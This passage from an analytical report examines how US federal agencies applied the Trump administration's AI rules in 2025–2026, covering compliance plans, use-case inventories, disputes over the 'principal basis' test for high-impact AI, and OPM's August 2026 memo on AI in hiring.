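Alder found industry largely pleased with the plan and civil society groups critical. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, called it "a blueprint to usher in a new era of U.S. AI dominance" and praised its support for energy production, exports and government adoption. The council's members, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, stood to gain from all three. By August 2026, however, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies contesting GSA's draft bias rules.

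Samir Jain, a vice president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the plan a "missed opportunity" because it lacked measures to make companies develop AI responsibly. He objected to the pressure on states and said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". But he welcomed the plan's support for open models and for better ways of evaluating AI.

The contract rules have so far been milder than Jain's phrase suggests, because they rely on disclosure and reasonable efforts. His colleague Quinn Anex-Ries told Will that GSA's scaled-back version would have "significantly fewer harmful effects", though an administration could still interpret it broadly to push vendors toward its politics. How agencies use their new right to test models will matter more than the wording of the rules.

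Alder also noted that the White House had carried over two of Biden's proposals: building data centers on federal land and continuing the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Trump's own permitting order nevertheless revoked Biden's order on data centers. Alder did not report that the White House also called for a "lean and sustainable" operation to follow the pilot.

In the plan, the White House gave several jobs to another holdover, the Commerce Department center that evaluates AI models. Alder later explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the center began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

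In 2026 the government also returned to examining top models before their release. Trump signed an order in June that set up a 30-day window in which developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Participation is voluntary, and the government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Biden had required developers only to report on their models. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is unclear whether Alder covered the framework. Her October article about the Commerce center concerns a 600-question chemistry test for AI models, not early access.

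## How agencies applied the new rules (September 2025 to late 2026)

OMB gave agencies until 30 September 2025 to publish a compliance plan and, for the first time, an AI strategy. In October, Miranda Nazzaro and Alder searched for both documents and reported in FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* that they had found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. They found neither document for nine of the two dozen or so CFO Act agencies. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown in their replies, although it began the day after the deadline.

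The plans varied widely. The Energy Department had set up a working group and written a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact, while Labor had a new assessment form. Transportation described a review committee and a database that tracks every determination and waiver. Three small agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, had no high-impact uses.

All except three of the plans covered waivers, but no agency said it had granted one. Some plans set strict conditions for waivers. The National Archives, for example, would allow them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

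In their plans, agencies named much the same obstacles to using AI as they had a year earlier, mainly poor data, old infrastructure and a lack of skilled staff. Greg Barbaccia had blamed bureaucracy and procurement in April, and the plans partly supported his view. The Energy Department complained, in almost the same words as in 2024, that staff couldn't use the latest tools because the services were still waiting for security approval. But data and infrastructure were among the problems agencies cited most often, and OMB's memos could do little to fix either.

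### The delayed inventories

In January 2026 Alder reported in FedScoop that OMB had sent agencies instructions for the 2025 AI use case inventory in June 2025 but had not published them. In earlier years the instructions were available online. FedScoop obtained the 2025 version independently. It told agencies to submit their inventories by 4 November and post them by 2 December. The submission deadline fell during the 43-day government shutdown, and the administration moved the posting deadline to 28 January.

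Without the instructions, an outsider could not tell whether an agency had left something out or OMB had never asked for it. For example, FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* reports that some agencies dropped OMB's question about where the public could find the privacy assessment for each use. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) kept the question but gave a location for just one of its nearly 450 uses.

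### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum risk management practices to their high-impact AI uses or end those uses. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Alder contributed reporting to the article but did not write it.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the most work to do. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The VA also retired four other uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that didn't meet the requirements.

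A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining uses. Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) had posted no updates, so Transportation's elaborate tracking system had not yet produced anything the public could check.

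The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI tools as no longer high-impact. Energy reclassified two Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA reclassified a records system. Both decisions are plausible, since such office software rarely determines anyone's rights. Energy also produced the only waiver that FedScoop described, for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver because the department did not classify it as high-impact.

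DHS was a more serious case. In January, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches people's faces and fingerprints against government records. ICE had not finished an impact assessment or monitoring plan for the app, and had no fail-safe or appeal process. OMB's rules let ICE keep using the app after 3 April only if ICE finished that work or obtained waivers.

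DHS did not post a revised inventory until July. It had generally completed the missing sections, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, but Quinn Anex-Ries asked what had been happening with these tools between April and July. Some of the revisions also removed information:

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ruled that an identity tool for travelers was not high-impact and erased what it had written about safeguards. It gave no reason, although OMB normally requires one.
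- ICE moved a license plate reader back to the pilot stage, where OMB's exemption may apply, and deleted every safeguard entry. The tool had been operating since September 2025.
- ICE listed a translation tool as deployed for the first time, with a start date of June 2025. It had been using the tool in immigration interviews for a year.

DHS also retired some tools, including the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since 2019 to rate how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. FedScoop reported no action by OMB against any agency that missed the deadline.

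Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, reported in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (15 April 2026) that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with VA's update, because VA's 90 uses alone would be at least a fifth of all deployed high-impact uses. Either her data predated the update, or VA listed some of the work only as in progress and she counted that as missing.

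### What the inventory counted

OMB published the consolidated inventory in April. Alder reported in FedScoop that it listed about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gave the exact total as 3,611 but put the increase at 105%.

The two outlets used different totals for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, the number Alder had reported in December 2024 before late submissions arrived. Alder's percentage fits the final total of 2,133, so hers is the better comparison. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had published a third figure in February, based on the 29 agencies that had posted inventories by then.

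| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final totals (Alder) | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| First 2024 total against final 2025 total (Government Executive) | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Active uses at 29 agencies (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | 1,684 | 2,987 | 77% |
| Final totals without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

The number of AI uses NASA reported rose from 18 to 425, which is more than a quarter of the government's increase. A spokeswoman told Alder that the agency's use of AI had not changed much, but that it was now reporting research and development projects it had previously left out. When Alder asked Wirtschafter whether the government's growth came from better reporting or from new uses, she said it was probably both, and also NASA.

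Even the corrected total overstates how much AI the agencies were using. About 9% of the entries were retired, and Wirtschafter found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known stage were pilots or had not yet been deployed.

Agencies reported more of the riskier uses in 2025 than in 2024, but these made up a smaller share of the total. They listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3% of the total, compared with 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, or 16.5%, in 2024. NASA's research projects lowered the 2025 share because the agency had only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 figure is 444 of 3,186, or 13.9%. Removing NASA's 18 entries from the 2024 total would change that year's share by less than a percentage point, so NASA explains only part of the fall.

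VA had by far the most high-impact uses, though not quite the majority Alder reported. Government Executive counted 215 there, or 48% of the 445 total. That count fits FedScoop's report that 59% of VA's 367 uses were high-impact.

### The dispute over "principal basis"

Agencies put 110 uses in a new category for those that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has decided are not. If they had accepted all 110 as high-impact, the high-impact share would have been 15.4%, close to the 2024 level. The comparison is rough because agencies could also overrule the presumption under Biden. Wirtschafter told Alder that many agencies justified their decisions by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

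DHS relied on this argument most visibly. In its January inventory, it put 46 active uses in the new category and classified 51 as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE's deportation officers use to extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that the tool produces only standardized addresses. Those addresses could well determine where officers go, though not whom they may arrest.

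HHS listed 13 uses in the new category and only two as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that three of the four uses HHS had marked as riskier in 2024 were still on the list, none of them as high-impact. One organizes information about parents and guardians separated from their children at the border. HHS said it only extracts key data from notices, which is a fair argument if staff check the results. Another, not yet deployed, would "do the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing scholarships, and HHS did not list it as presumed high-impact. That omission is much harder to defend, because OMB's definition covers access to education and a first score can decide which applicants are seriously considered. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

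Wirtschafter's comparison of the two inventories suggests that such reversals were not the norm. Of the riskier 2024 uses that she could match by agency and name, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and more than half lost the label on "principal basis" grounds. Eight other uses gained the label.

She also found that agencies interpreted the phrase in opposite ways. ICE decided that uses were not high-impact when the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. CBP, in the same department, labeled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. CBP's interpretation is closer to OMB's wording, "a principal basis". At the Justice Department, two offices gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has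 played a part in decisions about early release.

Alder quoted two critics of the test. Wirtschafter called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She argued that high-impact AI usually informs a human, and that it "can be really hard to tell" whether the AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

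Friedler's objection also applies to Young's definitions, which used the same phrase, "principal basis". It applies less to the old presumption, which required only significant influence. That is why FedScoop's HHS article could call the two administrations' definitions similar, while Wirtschafter wrote that the test had changed from influence to principal basis.

OMB had considered something like Friedler's alternative and rejected it. In a footnote to M-25-21, it says that AI "may be integrated in decision or activity pipelines" that are high-impact without itself being high-impact. Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it would cover search tools and transcription software that have little effect on the result. Young's wording fell between OMB's and Friedler's.

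### OPM's hiring memo

On 27 August 2026, Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told agencies in a memo that they might be harming federal hiring by not using AI. Alder covered the memo the next day in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM considers four uses generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files before a job offer and analyzing hiring data.

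Federal hiring decisions are on OMB's presumed list, so OPM had to explain why AI that helps evaluate applicants could be exempt from the safeguards. It argued that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI-assisted work. OPM accepted that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. It based the exemption on its view that "independent review, evaluation, and adoption supply the decision's own justification."

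In a blog post titled *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM chief information officer Adam Starr gave the example of AI that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official who then considers the whole application. He said that agencies had been "overly cautious" and too often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. ICE had treated its own résumé screener as high-impact. It began using the tool, which scored candidates with GPT-4, in January 2026 and had retired it by July.

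The memo contains conditions that Alder did not report. OPM says a use is high-impact, whatever the official procedure, if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the underlying record, or reject someone by repeating the AI's reasons without verifying them. Agencies must still assess each use and document their decision. In an appendix, OPM also extends its reasoning beyond the four uses to AI that scores or ranks candidates, provided that, among other conditions, an official reviews and certifies the results.

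Anex-Ries told Alder that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that "a tool can have a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not count as high-impact. He called the evaluation of applicants the "most striking example" because an AI summary or recommendation is likely to strongly influence who gets the job. He added that labeling such a tool high-impact would not ban it, and OPM says the same.

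Anex-Ries has the stronger argument. OPM asks what justified the decision, but an official who reads the AI's summary first can be swayed by it and still write a justification that cites only the résumé. OPM also treats the human's judgment and the AI's output as alternatives, although OMB's wording allows both to be principal bases for the same decision. A full independent review also takes time that agencies hope to save. OPM wants to cut the average hiring time from 87 days to 80.

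Staff cuts make thorough review even harder. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that an Agriculture Department IT official used that word in October to describe keeping a human in the loop. Meanwhile, agencies were extending AI to other parts of hiring. Days after OPM's memo, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that AI would soon be used in interviews for some applicants, a use not among OPM's four.

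The August article appears to be Alder's latest on these rules. She has since written for FedScoop about staff use of AI at the Medicare and Medicaid agency (*Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage*, 2026) and a chatbot for workforce data (*OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data*, 2026).

M-25-21 was still in force when OPM issued its memo, since Kupor told agencies to follow M-25-21 wherever the two conflicted. OMB does not appear to have replaced it after that. Auditors also checked how agencies used M-25-21's categories. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by the April deadline, and in late September its inspector general called on the agency to classify them better, as Matt Bracken reported in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).
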